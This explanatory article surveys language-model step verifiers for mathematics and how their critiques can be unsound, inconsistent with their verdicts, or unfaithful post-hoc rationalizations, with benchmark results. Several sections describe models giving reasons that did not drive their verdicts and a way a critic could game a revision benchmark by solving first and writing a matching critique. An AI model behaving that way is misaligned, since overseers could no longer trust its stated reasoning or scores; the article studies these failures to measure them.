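# Wrong, contradictory and unfaithful critiques from language models that check reasoning steps

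## What does a step verifier that writes critiques do, and in what ways can a critique be bad?

A generative step verifier is a language model that checks a solution one step at a time. For each step, it writes a short critique, then judges the step correct or incorrect. Developers use such verifiers mostly on mathematics, either to pick the best of many candidate solutions or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Developers have the verifier write critiques in the hope that this will improve its verdicts and let people see the reasons for them. Both hopes depend on the quality of the critique, which can be bad in several different ways.

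### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Step verifiers are a kind of reward model, a model that takes a problem and a solution and returns a score for the solution's quality. An outcome reward model scores only the whole solution or its final answer, while a process reward model scores each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both for a question $q$ and a solution $x$. The outcome model computes $p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$, the probability that the final answer is correct. The process model computes $p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, the probability that step $t$ is correct given the question and the steps before it.

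The distinction matters because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), doctoral-level mathematicians checked solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% had at least one wrong step on grade-school problems and 18.8% on competition problems from the MATH set. The shares were 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two sets of roughly olympiad difficulty. An outcome model that made no mistakes would still accept all of these flawed solutions.

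*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had already drawn this distinction, separating final-answer error from trace error, meaning mistakes in the reasoning itself. Outcome feedback reduced final-answer error with relatively little labelling, while process feedback, or something similar, helped reduce trace error. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models had to choose the best of 500 solutions, and those trained on step labels chose better than those trained on outcomes, regardless of the amount of training data.

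In practice, the distinction is less sharp than the formulas suggest. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model asked only about the final answer can still go through the steps in its own reasoning before it replies.

### Verifiers that only score and verifiers that write

The simplest process reward model returns only a number. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) gives the score for step $t$ as $r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$, where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\sigma$ maps the output to the range from 0 to 1. A reader who sees a score of 0.12 for step 4, for example, has to guess why. A generative verifier first samples a critique, $z_t \sim p_\phi(z_t \mid x, s_{1:t})$, and then computes the score from the problem, the steps and the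 critique, $r_t = h_\psi(x, s_{1:t}, z_t)$.

Some researchers use "generative" more loosely. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any model that learns to emit a special token for "no error", whether or not it writes a critique first. Only the narrow sense is useful for studying bad critiques, since a verifier that emits a single token writes no critique.

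Writing a critique does not reliably make a verifier's verdicts better. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model twice on the same verification data, once to give bare step verdicts and once to write a rationale before each verdict. The bare version scored 67.5 on ProcessBench (explained below) and the writing version 65.7. However, a solver trained with the writing version as its source of reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 44.1% for one trained with the bare version. When Ye and colleagues prompted a 72-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning it, asking for a rationale modestly improved its detection of wrong steps. The clearest benefit is that a verifier that writes can learn from less data. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a verifier called ThinkPRM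 on 1,000 written verifications containing about 8,000 step labels, and it beat a score-only model trained on about 712,000 labels.

### One verification from start to finish

In ThinkPRM's training data, for example, the model receives a problem, a solution with one step per line, and an instruction to review the steps. For each step, it must write a critique, then "The step is" followed by "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. It must stop at the first incorrect step.

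One problem asks for the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet, and the solution has seven steps. Step 2 sets up the equation 4s = 32 for the side length s. The critique of that step states that the perimeter is 32 feet and that the equation properly relates it to the side, and the verdict is "correct". Step 3 divides by 4 to get s = 8. The critique repeats the division, and the verdict is also "correct". After the seventh step, a final question asks whether the whole solution is correct, and the answer is "Yes".

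The number comes out of the words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. At the position of the verdict, the probability of "correct" can serve as the score of the step. For a whole solution Khalifa and colleagues let the model write up to 8,192 tokens, append the question "Is the solution correct?", and compute

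$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Whatever probability lies on other words drops out.

The score comes from a single position in the text. The critique can influence the score because the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, but the verdict does not have to agree with the critique.

A critique is also only one draw among many. On a second run the same verifier may write a different critique of the same step and reach a different verdict. Some researchers exploit this. Ye and colleagues sample ten critiques of each step and estimate the verdict's overall probability from them:

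$$p(e \mid x) = \sum_c p(e \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x),$$

where $e$ is the verdict, $c$ a critique and $x$ the problem with its steps. Rahman and colleagues produce sixteen verifications of a solution, take a majority vote on each step, and then keep, at random, one verification whose verdicts match the vote. In both procedures the verdicts do the voting. A critique survives because its verdict was popular, whatever its reasons.

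### Sound, consistent and faithful critiques

Suppose a shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. A model offers this solution:

- Step 1: The sale price is 80% of the original price.
- Step 2: The original price is 40 / 0.8.
- Step 3: 40 / 0.8 = 48.

The first two steps are right. The third is wrong because 40 / 0.8 is 50. (Adding 20% to 40 gives 48.) A good critique of step 3 would read: "40 / 0.8 = 50, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. The step has 48." The verdict would be "incorrect". Here are three bad critiques.

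| Fault | Step | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory verdict | 3 | "Dividing 40 by 0.8 gives 50, and the step has 48." | correct |
| Invented error | 1 | "A 20% discount takes 20 dollars off, so the sale price is the original price minus 20 dollars, which is not 80% of it." | incorrect |
| Confident approval | 3 | "The division is clean and gives 48. As a check, 48 is exactly 20% more than 40, which fits the discount." | correct |

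A critique is sound if its claims about the step are true. The contradictory critique is sound because both of its claims are true. The critique that invents an error is unsound. The confident approval is also unsound, because the arithmetic in its check is correct but proves nothing about the division.

A critique is consistent if the verdict follows from it. The contradictory critique fails this test, but the other two pass because anyone who believed them would reach the verifier's verdict.

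Real critiques can be harder to classify. Khalifa and colleagues give an example in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checks a geometry solution. The model says that one description may be inaccurate and that a symmetry argument is not fully explained, then concludes, "So, I'll say yes, but with some reservations." These doubts don't amount to a claim that the step is wrong, so whether "yes" contradicts them depends on how strictly one reads them.

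A critique is faithful if it gives the considerations that determined the verdict. Reading the critiques in the table can't establish this, because the evidence lies in how the verifier behaves when something changes. For example, a verifier might write the good critique of step 3 but mark the last step incorrect whenever the solution ends without a dollar sign. The critique's arithmetic is true and the verdict follows from it. But if someone replaces 48 with 50 in the solution, the verdict stays "incorrect" and only the critique changes, because the missing dollar sign determined the verdict. Such a critique is a post-hoc rationalization, a text written to fit a verdict already settled on other grounds. This can happen even when the verdict comes after the critique, because the model may have been bound for that verdict before it wrote the first word.

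Soundness compares the critique with the step, consistency compares it with the verdict, and faithfulness compares it with the process that produced the verdict, so the three properties are independent. The dollar-sign critique is sound and consistent but not faithful. The invented error may well be faithful, if the verifier really does treat 20% as 20 dollars, in which case the critique is consistent and faithful but not sound. A critique can also be sound and faithful but not consistent. For example, a verifier might judge step 3 "correct" and write, "The quotient is 50 and the step has 48, which is close." Both claims are true, and the closeness may really have led to the verdict, but the verdict does not follow from them.

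A critique can be bad even when its verdict is right. A verifier can correctly reject step 3 but give the false reason that 40 / 0.8 is 32. It can also write that step 3 carries out the division from step 2, which is true but supports neither verdict. If a critique is sound and strictly consistent, its verdict must be right, but the converse does not hold.

Papers use terms for critique quality inconsistently, especially "faithful". *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls a critique faithful when the problems it reports really exist in the proof, which is soundness, not faithfulness as defined above. The distinction affects what a critique can be used for. Khalifa and colleagues value written verification partly because it shows the verifier's reasoning, and for that purpose a critique must be faithful in the sense defined above, not just sound.

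### False alarms and missed errors

The verdict can also be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a correct step or solution that the verifier judges incorrect, as with the invented error in step 1. A missed error is an incorrect step or solution that it judges correct, as with the contradictory critique and the confident approval.

Many papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but they disagree on what counts as positive. Shao and colleagues describe models that declare faulty proofs valid as having high false-positive rates, so their false positive is a missed error. Ye and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their introduction calls a right answer reached by spurious reasoning a false positive, but their evaluation treats a step that contains an error as the positive class, so a false positive there would be a false alarm. Anyone comparing these rates across papers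 has to check each paper's convention first.

The two kinds of mistake also need to be counted separately, because wrong steps are rare. In the 1,152 steps that Ye and colleagues tested, 11.2% contained an error, so a verifier that approved everything would have had an accuracy of 0.889. Their model's accuracy was 0.838 with bare verdicts and 0.774 with rationales. But its F1 for the erroneous steps, which combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of errors caught, was higher with rationales (0.400) than with bare verdicts (0.352).

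### ProcessBench and its F1

ProcessBench is the most cited test for step verifiers of this kind, and papers from September 2026 still use it. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from four mathematics datasets. At least three experts looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. When they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added annotators until three agreed, up to a limit of five, and discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed.

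The verifier must return the index of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. For the shirt solution, the right answer is 2. The benchmark stops at the first error because whether later steps are correct is debatable. For example, if the shirt solution had a fourth step, "the discount was 48 − 40 = 8 dollars", the subtraction would be correct but based on a wrong premise.

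A verifier that only outputs scores needs a threshold to identify the first wrong step. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) selects the first step whose score falls below 0.5. A verifier that writes critiques goes through the solution paragraph by paragraph and puts the index of the first wrong one in a box at the end.

The benchmark then computes two accuracies, one on the flawed solutions and one on the flawless ones. Its F1 is their harmonic mean:

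$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This F1 differs from that of Ye and colleagues, who compute theirs over single steps. This F1 is a harmonic mean, so it is low when a verifier does badly on either flawed or flawless solutions. On the grade-school problems, a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, got 100% of the flawless solutions right but only 7.7% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 14.3. The ordinary average would be 53.9. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B found the first error in 41.9% of flawed solutions but accepted only 2.7% of the flawless ones, for an F1 of 5.1. Both are weak models from 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 over the four sets that year.

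The accuracy on flawed solutions mixes both kinds of mistake. A verifier that objects to step 1 of the shirt solution is marked wrong for a false alarm, and one that returns −1 is marked wrong for a missed error. Some papers report a different quantity on the same data. In their basic prompt, Khalifa and colleagues ask for a yes or no on the whole solution, and they list a random baseline of 39.1 on OlympiadBench, far more than guessing among nine or so steps could score. Their F1 therefore appears to grade whole-solution verdicts, and it is not comparable to scores for finding the first wrong step.

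The F1 depends only on the index, not on the critique. For most of the open models that Zheng and colleagues prompted, the index is the majority choice among eight samples, so it need not rest on any single line of reasoning. A verifier that rejects step 3 of the shirt solution because 40 / 0.8 is 50 gets the same credit as one that rejects it because it miscalculates 40 / 0.8 as 32.

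## How can a critique be judged separately from its verdict?

A right verdict often comes with a bad critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, critique solutions to problems from the MATH set, and graduate students in science and engineering rated each analysis. The model's verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but the analysis was bad in almost a third of those (26.0% of all cases). In some of these, the model rejected a wrong solution without finding its real error. In others, it approved a right solution but claimed that one of its steps was wrong.

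The study was small. Its percentages are consistent with 32 bad analyses among 100 right verdicts, so the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 42%. The students also applied a more lenient test to critiques with a wrong verdict, counting them as "high-quality" as long as the analysis did not contradict the verdict. The 69.9% of critiques that they rated high-quality therefore includes 14.6 percentage points from critiques that argued consistently for the wrong conclusion.

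Rating critiques by hand is slow and requires experts, so researchers have tried using an answer key, a checklist, a reviser, or evidence that anyone can check instead.

### An answer key of errors

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs with an answer key. Language models wrote the proofs for university problems, up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and marked fatal errors, which break the argument, and recoverable errors, which are local slips that a small correction would fix. ProcessBench marks only the earliest error, which in a long proof may be a trivial slip well before the real failure. The VerifierBench key therefore gives the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, and a comment explaining what is wrong.

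The model under test reads the problem and the proof, then writes an assessment and a list of errors. A grader model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, compares both with the key. An objection counts as a match only if it names a step that the experts marked and gives essentially the same reason. It must also be grounded, meaning that the text of the proof supports it, so an objection to a claim the proof never makes fails.

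One proof in the set is meant to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The experts marked a fatal error at step 9, where the only stationary curve (one whose perimeter does not change to first order under small deformations) is taken to be the minimum without a proof that a minimum exists. They also marked a recoverable error in a sign convention at step 5. A critique gets a credit of 1.0 for finding both errors, 0.75 for finding only the one at step 9, and 0 for approving the proof. A critique that rejects the proof only because of the sign convention gets 0.5, although its verdict is right.

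The experts did not have to record anything after the first fatal error. If a proof breaks at step 4, a critic that objects to step 7 is therefore not penalized just because the experts recorded no error there. The grader can still count the objection as a false alarm if it misrepresents what step 7 contains.

Kong and colleagues scored eleven models twice, once on the verdict alone and once on the verdict and critique together. The scores below are for invalid proofs, out of 100.

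| Model | Verdict alone | Verdict and critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Across all eleven, the score fell by 12.3 points on average. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach right verdicts by wrong or incomplete reasoning. This is surely true of some verdicts, but it is harder to say how many, because the second column appears to be an average of the credits. If so, GPT-5.5 earned an average of about 0.75 for each invalid proof it rejected. It would get this average if every critique found the fatal error but missed a minor one, or if half the critiques were perfect and the other half objected to the wrong thing. The share of unfounded rejections could therefore be anywhere from zero to about one half.

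Critiques of valid proofs are hardly checked. When the experts and the critic both accept a proof, the critic gets full credit, whatever reasons it gives. Scoring the critique as well as the verdict changed the scores on valid proofs by at most 2.6 points for any model.

The grader is instructed to treat the experts' annotations as the truth and not to recheck the proof, so a critic that finds a flaw the experts missed is marked as raising a false alarm. The annotators also saw model-written assessments, which they were warned not to trust but which could have steered them towards the errors that models tend to notice. A proof with only recoverable errors counts as incorrect, even though the annotation guidelines allow that such errors need not invalidate a proof. A critic that notices a harmless notation slip and ignores it therefore gets no credit.

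The grader could also share the critics' mistakes. Here it was one of the models under test, and as a verifier it rejected fewer than two fifths of the invalid proofs. But the grader had an answer key, so it mainly had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. A weak verifier can evidently grade well when it has the answers. Its mathematical ability still matters when an objection is worded unusually or when it must decide whether the proof supports a claim.

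The figures in the table are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kong and colleagues deliberately picked proofs on which a verifier model was inconsistent from one run to the next. The critics also judged whole proofs, not single steps.

### A checklist of points

A critique can identify the main error correctly and still get details wrong. One way to capture this is to split the critique into points, as *ENGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does. It trains reward models that compare two responses and write a critique supporting the one they prefer, so its results come from comparisons, not from step verification.

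One model first writes a list of the points that a good critique of the two responses should make. A second model then labels each point as matched, missing (left out or covered incompletely) or incorrect (misstated). With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

The method also applies to the shirt solution, in which step 3 claims that 40 / 0.8 = 48. A list for that step might contain three points: the quotient is 50, the step gives 48, and 48 is the result of adding 20% to 40. A critique that makes the first two points and omits the third scores 4/5, or 0.8. If it makes the first two but attributes the 48 to a misread price, it scores 4/6, or 0.67, because a misstated point lowers the score more than an omitted one.

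However, the formula counts only the points on the list. If the critique makes all three points and then adds that step 1 is wrong because a 20% discount means 20 dollars off, it still scores 1.0, because nothing on the list concerns step 1. Under the VerifierBench rules, the critique would lose its full credit for this invented error.

The list itself can also be wrong. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs, and a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned these into reference lists. For the other pairs, the list-writing model had to generalize from those examples. If it puts a false point on a list, critiques that repeat the falsehood earn credit for it. The list writer, the checker and the critic are also adaptations of the same base model, so a misconception in that model could pass through all three. (Li and colleagues use the score mainly as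 a reward in training.)

In the evaluation, a separate model, GPT-5.5, compared critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgments. A critique counted as unreliable if its core arguments agreed with the human's by half or less. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the full method picked the better response 77.7% of the time, and 17.1% of its right choices had an unreliable critique. When the same model was trained without the checklist score in its reward, it was right 76.7% of the time, but 25.8% of its right choices had an unreliable critique. Comparing only accuracy would have shown the one-point difference but missed the difference of almost nine points in unreliable critiques.

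These percentages depend heavily on the measure used. With the same judge and dataset, the better of the two models scored only 19.4 out of 100 on a stricter measure of overlap with the human critiques. A human critique includes only the points one person chose from everything worth mentioning, so a low overlap doesn't show that the rest of the model's critique is false.

### A reviser who uses the critique

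Tang and colleagues judge critiques by the corrections they lead to, without comparing texts. They reason that a good critique should help someone fix the solution, and that it is easy to check whether the fixed solution is right. Their benchmark has 2,093 solutions, about half of them wrong, from five mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice datasets. The model under test critiques each solution step by step, stops at the first error, keeps the steps before it and rewrites the rest. Its score is the share of final answers that are right.

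In one example, Dennis and Edward each need 48 minutes to mow a lawn, Shawn needs 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The solution calculates 2.5 lawns each for Dennis and Edward, rounds both down to 2, and gets a total of 9. According to the critique, the rounding is wrong because the three work together and their partial lawns add up. The revision uses their combined rate of one lawn every 12 minutes and gets the correct answer, 10.

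A model that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 57.2% and GPT-4o 55.1%, while OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 65.6%. But Qwen and GPT-4o did better when they solved the problems from scratch, scoring 64.0% and 58.6%, so either could have raised its score by ignoring the given solution, working out the answer itself and writing a critique to match.

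Tang and colleagues wrote a check in which another model looks for outputs that solve the problem before critiquing it, or that name an error and then work around it. When experts reviewed 100 critiques by hand, 98% followed the required order, and the researchers made the check optional. The check covers only the visible text, though. o1-mini reasons at length before it replies and doesn't show that reasoning, so it may have solved the problem before writing a critique that appears first.

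Even an honest reviser can hide a bad critique. Suppose a critic rejects step 3 of the shirt solution because "40 / 0.8 is 32". A capable reviser will redo the division and get 50, and the critic will receive full credit. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a reviser told only "incorrect" has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right answer. A sound critique can also fail to produce a correct answer because the reviser can't do the mathematics. In a separate test with only wrong solutions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct repaired 80.6% on ARC, a set of school science questions, but 16.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. The GPQA figure could reflect poor critiques, poor knowledge of science or both.

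A partial remedy is to have different models write the critique and the revision. Li and colleagues gave critiques from several reward models to the same two editors, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, which revised answers to mathematics, coding and open-ended questions. Critiques from their own method led to the largest gains. Because the editors were the same, their ability can't explain why one critic did better than another. A strong editor can still shrink the differences between critics, since every critic looks useful when the editor would have fixed the answer unaided. A good control would be to give the same editors only the word "incorrect" and measure how much of the gain remains.

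### Evidence that anyone can check

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires a critic who claims an error to supply a witness, which is evidence of the error that a judge can check from a short excerpt. A witness may be a counterexample, a faulty line of algebra or a failing test. For step 3 of the shirt solution, a witness is that 0.8 × 48 = 38.4, not 40. The invented objection to step 1 cannot meet this requirement, because 20% of a 50-dollar shirt is 10 dollars.

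Some errors need a more careful choice of witness. The proof in VerifierBench correctly concludes that the circle has the shortest perimeter, so only its reasoning has a counterexample. The function $x^3$ is one, because its only stationary point, at 0, is not a minimum. When a critic objects that an answer omits something needed to check it, the only witness is the gap, and judges may disagree on how much a proof can leave out.

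Marro and colleagues had eight models each write a question in 44 areas of mathematics, and the other models answered it. The model that wrote a question could accept an answer or challenge it with a witness, and the answering model could defend itself in a short debate. The remaining models then voted. If they disagreed, the claim went to humans with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science.

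The question authors claimed an error in 618 answers. The panel of models upheld 566 of these claims, rejected 10 and passed 44 to humans (the published counts add up to 620). In the main experiment, humans ruled on 61 claims of all kinds. The high rate of upheld claims therefore mostly reflects agreement between models, which can make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a proxy for ground truth, agreed with the critics in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the critic, but it is also a language model. The correlations of 0.98 and above between human and model adjudicators appear to compare the resulting rankings of models, and a ranking can stay the same even when many claims are misjudged.

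The rules for upholding a claim matter as much as the judges. If an answer is wrong but the critic has misdiagnosed the error, the judges must reject the claim. This separates the critique from the verdict more cleanly than VerifierBench, which gives half credit for rejecting an answer for the wrong reason. However, the judges uphold a critique that reports one real error and one invented one. A critic can therefore add false objections to a true one without penalty, unless it makes so many claims that the judges reject them all, which never happened in the experiment.

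A critic that approves an answer offers no witness, and the question authors accepted 1,201 answers. Some of these were certainly wrong. Among pairs of answers to the same question that nobody had proved wrong, GPT-5.4 found that 4.2% were incompatible, so each of those pairs contained at least one undetected error. When GPT-3.5 had written one of the two answers, 14% to 18% of pairs were incompatible. This count misses wrong answers that agree with each other.

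Approvals are a bigger problem for a step verifier because wrong steps are rare, so a good verifier mostly writes reasons for accepting steps. Graders could use a checklist to judge those reasons if someone first listed what a proper check of a correct step has to involve. For a simple division, that might be redoing the calculation, and for a step that cites a theorem, it would include checking that the theorem's conditions hold.

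## How often does the verdict disagree with the critique?

A verifier's verdict on a step can contradict its own critique, for example when it writes that 40 / 0.8 is 50 but still marks step 3 of the shirt solution correct. Its overall verdict can also contradict its step verdicts, for example when it marks step 3 incorrect but accepts the whole solution. A verdict can also be correct even though the reason given for it is false.

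A literature search found no direct count of either kind of contradiction in generative step verifiers. Rahman and colleagues' prompt for reviewing a verification lists "Inconsistent final verdict" among the common errors, but they don't count how often it occurs. The best evidence comes from code review, judges that apply lists of rules, and models that compare two answers. In these tasks, right verdicts with wrong reasons are common. Outright contradictions are fairly rare overall, though some models often contradict their own approvals.

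### Step verdicts that contradict their critique

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, each with a description of what it should do. The programs came in pairs, one correct and one buggy. The models had to decide whether each program met its description without running it. One prompt asked only for yes or no, and another asked for a short explanation after the answer. The longest prompt asked for the answer first and then, if it was no, for a justification and a corrected program.

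GPT-4o then read each verdict with its explanation and labelled the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. It was instructed to ignore whether the code was correct and to check only whether the explanation supported the verdict.

When reviewing code, GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of these cases it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of these cases it accepted code while listing defects in it. The contradictions from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B were also more often of this second kind, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were split more evenly between the two.

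These counts can't be compared directly because the models approved very different numbers of programs. GPT-4o rejected so much correct code that about 88% of its verdicts were rejections, so contradictions scattered at random would also have fallen mostly on rejections. The last two columns below give rough estimates of the rates, calculated by dividing the contradictions by the number of approvals and rejections implied by Jin and Chen's published error rates.

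| Model | Contradictions | Share that were approvals | Approvals contradicted | Rejections contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 7% | about 1% | about 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 88% | about 12% | about 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 73% | about 33% | about 1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 158 | 72% | about 15% | about 2% |

Each model gave over 2,800 verdicts under the two prompts that asked for reasons, so between 2% and 5% of all its verdicts were contradictory. GPT-4o's figure of 93% mostly reflects how often it rejected code. The other three models were far more likely to contradict an approval than a rejection. Llama approved only about 215 programs, and for roughly a third of them it described a fault in the code in its explanation. The true share may be higher, because the longest prompt didn't ask for a reason after a yes, so some approvals had no explanation that could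 contradict them.

GPT-4o also labelled many explanations unclear, meaning too vague or mixed to support either verdict. More than half of Gemini's 313 contradictory or unclear explanations were unclear. Asking for a corrected program raised GPT-4o's total of contradictory and unclear explanations from 24 to 39 but lowered Gemini's from 185 to 128.

GPT-4o checked the explanations, including its own, and may have judged its own more leniently. More importantly, the prompts asked for the verdict first, while a generative step verifier writes its critique first, so these results apply to it only partly. The models also judged whole programs, not single steps.

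### Why a verdict might contradict its critique

Several explanations are plausible, but none of them has a direct test behind it.

One possible cause is the order of the answer. A model that has to say yes or no first does so before writing any analysis, and may then find a defect while explaining its approval. If the critique comes first, the verdict can take it into account, so contradictions should be rarer. This remains a hypothesis, because Jin and Chen didn't run their prompts in the reverse order. Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow them, either. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a model that answered questions from documents sometimes reasoned that it had enough evidence and then refused to answer, claiming that it had found nothing relevant.

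Another possible cause is that a model tends to look for faults whenever it has to explain itself. Its explanations would then agree with its rejections and often contradict its approvals. This fits Llama better than a bias towards one label regardless of the critique, because Llama rejected about 93% of the programs but contradicted itself mostly when it approved one. In a verifier that writes its critique before its verdict, the same tendency would cause fewer contradictions but more false alarms, because the verdict would follow the critique.

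A verifier that reasons at length can also reverse its conclusion late in the critique. For example, it might argue for several paragraphs that step 3 of the shirt solution is correct, then calculate in its last sentence that 0.8 × 48 is 38.4 and mark the step incorrect. The verdict follows from the last sentence and contradicts everything before it. Whether this counts as a contradiction depends on whether the checker reads the whole critique or only its conclusion.

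Chance can also produce contradictions, because the verdict is a single token. If the model gives the matching label a probability of 98% after a clear critique, a verifier that samples its verdicts will pick the wrong label for 2% of steps, and about 18% of ten-step solutions will contain at least one such contradiction ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). Always taking the more probable label removes these contradictions, but it doesn't help when the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.52 after a critique that describes a serious error. A score computed from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" has a related weakness, because the formula returns a number for any text, including a chain that never reached a verdict.

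Some researchers directly train models not to contradict themselves. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* adds a reward from a separate model that estimates whether the reasoning implies the final decision. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a judge model only if its reasons necessitate its label. Both methods target consistency, but a consistent critique can still report errors that don't exist.

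### Overall verdicts that contradict the step verdicts

The closest evidence here comes from judges that apply a list of rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations between users and AI systems, along with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. A conversation violates the ruleset if it violates any rule, much as a solution is flawed if any of its steps is wrong. The judges could answer "yes" (1), "unsure" (½) or "no" (0). For a conversation $s$ and a ruleset $C$ with rules $c_i$, the verdicts are inconsistent when

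$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s),$$

where $Y_C(s)$ is the verdict on the whole ruleset and $Y_{c_i}(s)$ is the verdict on one rule.

In one setup, the judge gave a verdict on every rule and then an overall verdict in the same reply. The inconsistency rate was close to zero, so the models could reliably combine dozens of their own verdicts. In the other setup, the judge assessed each rule in a separate call, and Liao and colleagues compared those verdicts with its verdict on the whole ruleset. The inconsistency rate was roughly 10% to 30% for rulesets of two rules and 40% to 80% for the full set of 57.

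In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old. The AI gave dosing figures and said that in the parent's place it would probably try melatonin. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against regulated advice, it judged that the reply violated the rule, but when given all 57 rules, it found no major violation.

Some of the increase with ruleset size is arithmetic. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate calls, it will report at least one among 57 rules about 44% of the time, even if seeing the rules together doesn't affect its judgement. But this can't explain the results for individual rules. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw them inside the full ruleset, and in almost all of these cases the judge was more lenient.

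This suggests that when a step verifier writes its critiques and verdicts in one pass, its overall verdict will usually agree with its step verdicts. However, this agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The judges were consistent within a reply even though many of their rule verdicts had shifted from what they would have been in a separate call, and the same could happen to step verdicts. Rahman and colleagues found that a verifier given the correct final answer as a reference marked flawed steps correct if the solution's answer was right, and sound steps incorrect if the answer was wrong. Such a verifier's step verdicts can agree with its overall verdict because both depend on the final answer.

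The comparison with rules is imperfect because one rule may properly limit another, so judging them together can sometimes be better. Steps depend on each other in a more fixed way, since a step uses the results of the steps before it. No study of rules can show how much reading step 4 should change a verifier's judgment of step 3.

Requiring a verdict on each rule does not reliably make a model's judgment of the full ruleset agree with its separate judgments of the rules. Compared with asking only for an overall verdict, it reduced inconsistency with the separate calls for three of the six models and increased it for two. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full ruleset matched its separate verdicts on the rules, and its inconsistency rate on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the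 full ruleset but only 3.7% of those on individual rules. Their measure does not identify which of two conflicting verdicts is wrong, and they point out that training the individual verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid.

Asking a model to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one can also produce conflicting verdicts. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its choices in 23.3% of cases.

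### Computing the overall verdict from the steps

If an overall verdict can contradict the step verdicts, the simplest repair is to stop asking the model for one. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines a solution $S$ to a problem $P$ as correct only if all of its $n$ steps are:

$$\mathrm{Correctness}(S \mid P) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i \mid P, H_{i-1}).$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $H_{i-1}$ is the solution through the previous step. For the shirt solution, the product is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, so the verdict is "incorrect". A short program can compute this without error. *AgentV-RL* (2026) instead has the verifier decide the overall verdict, instructing it to answer "false" if any step contained errors. A model can fail to follow this instruction, although the rule study suggests that this is rare when all the verdicts are in the same reply.

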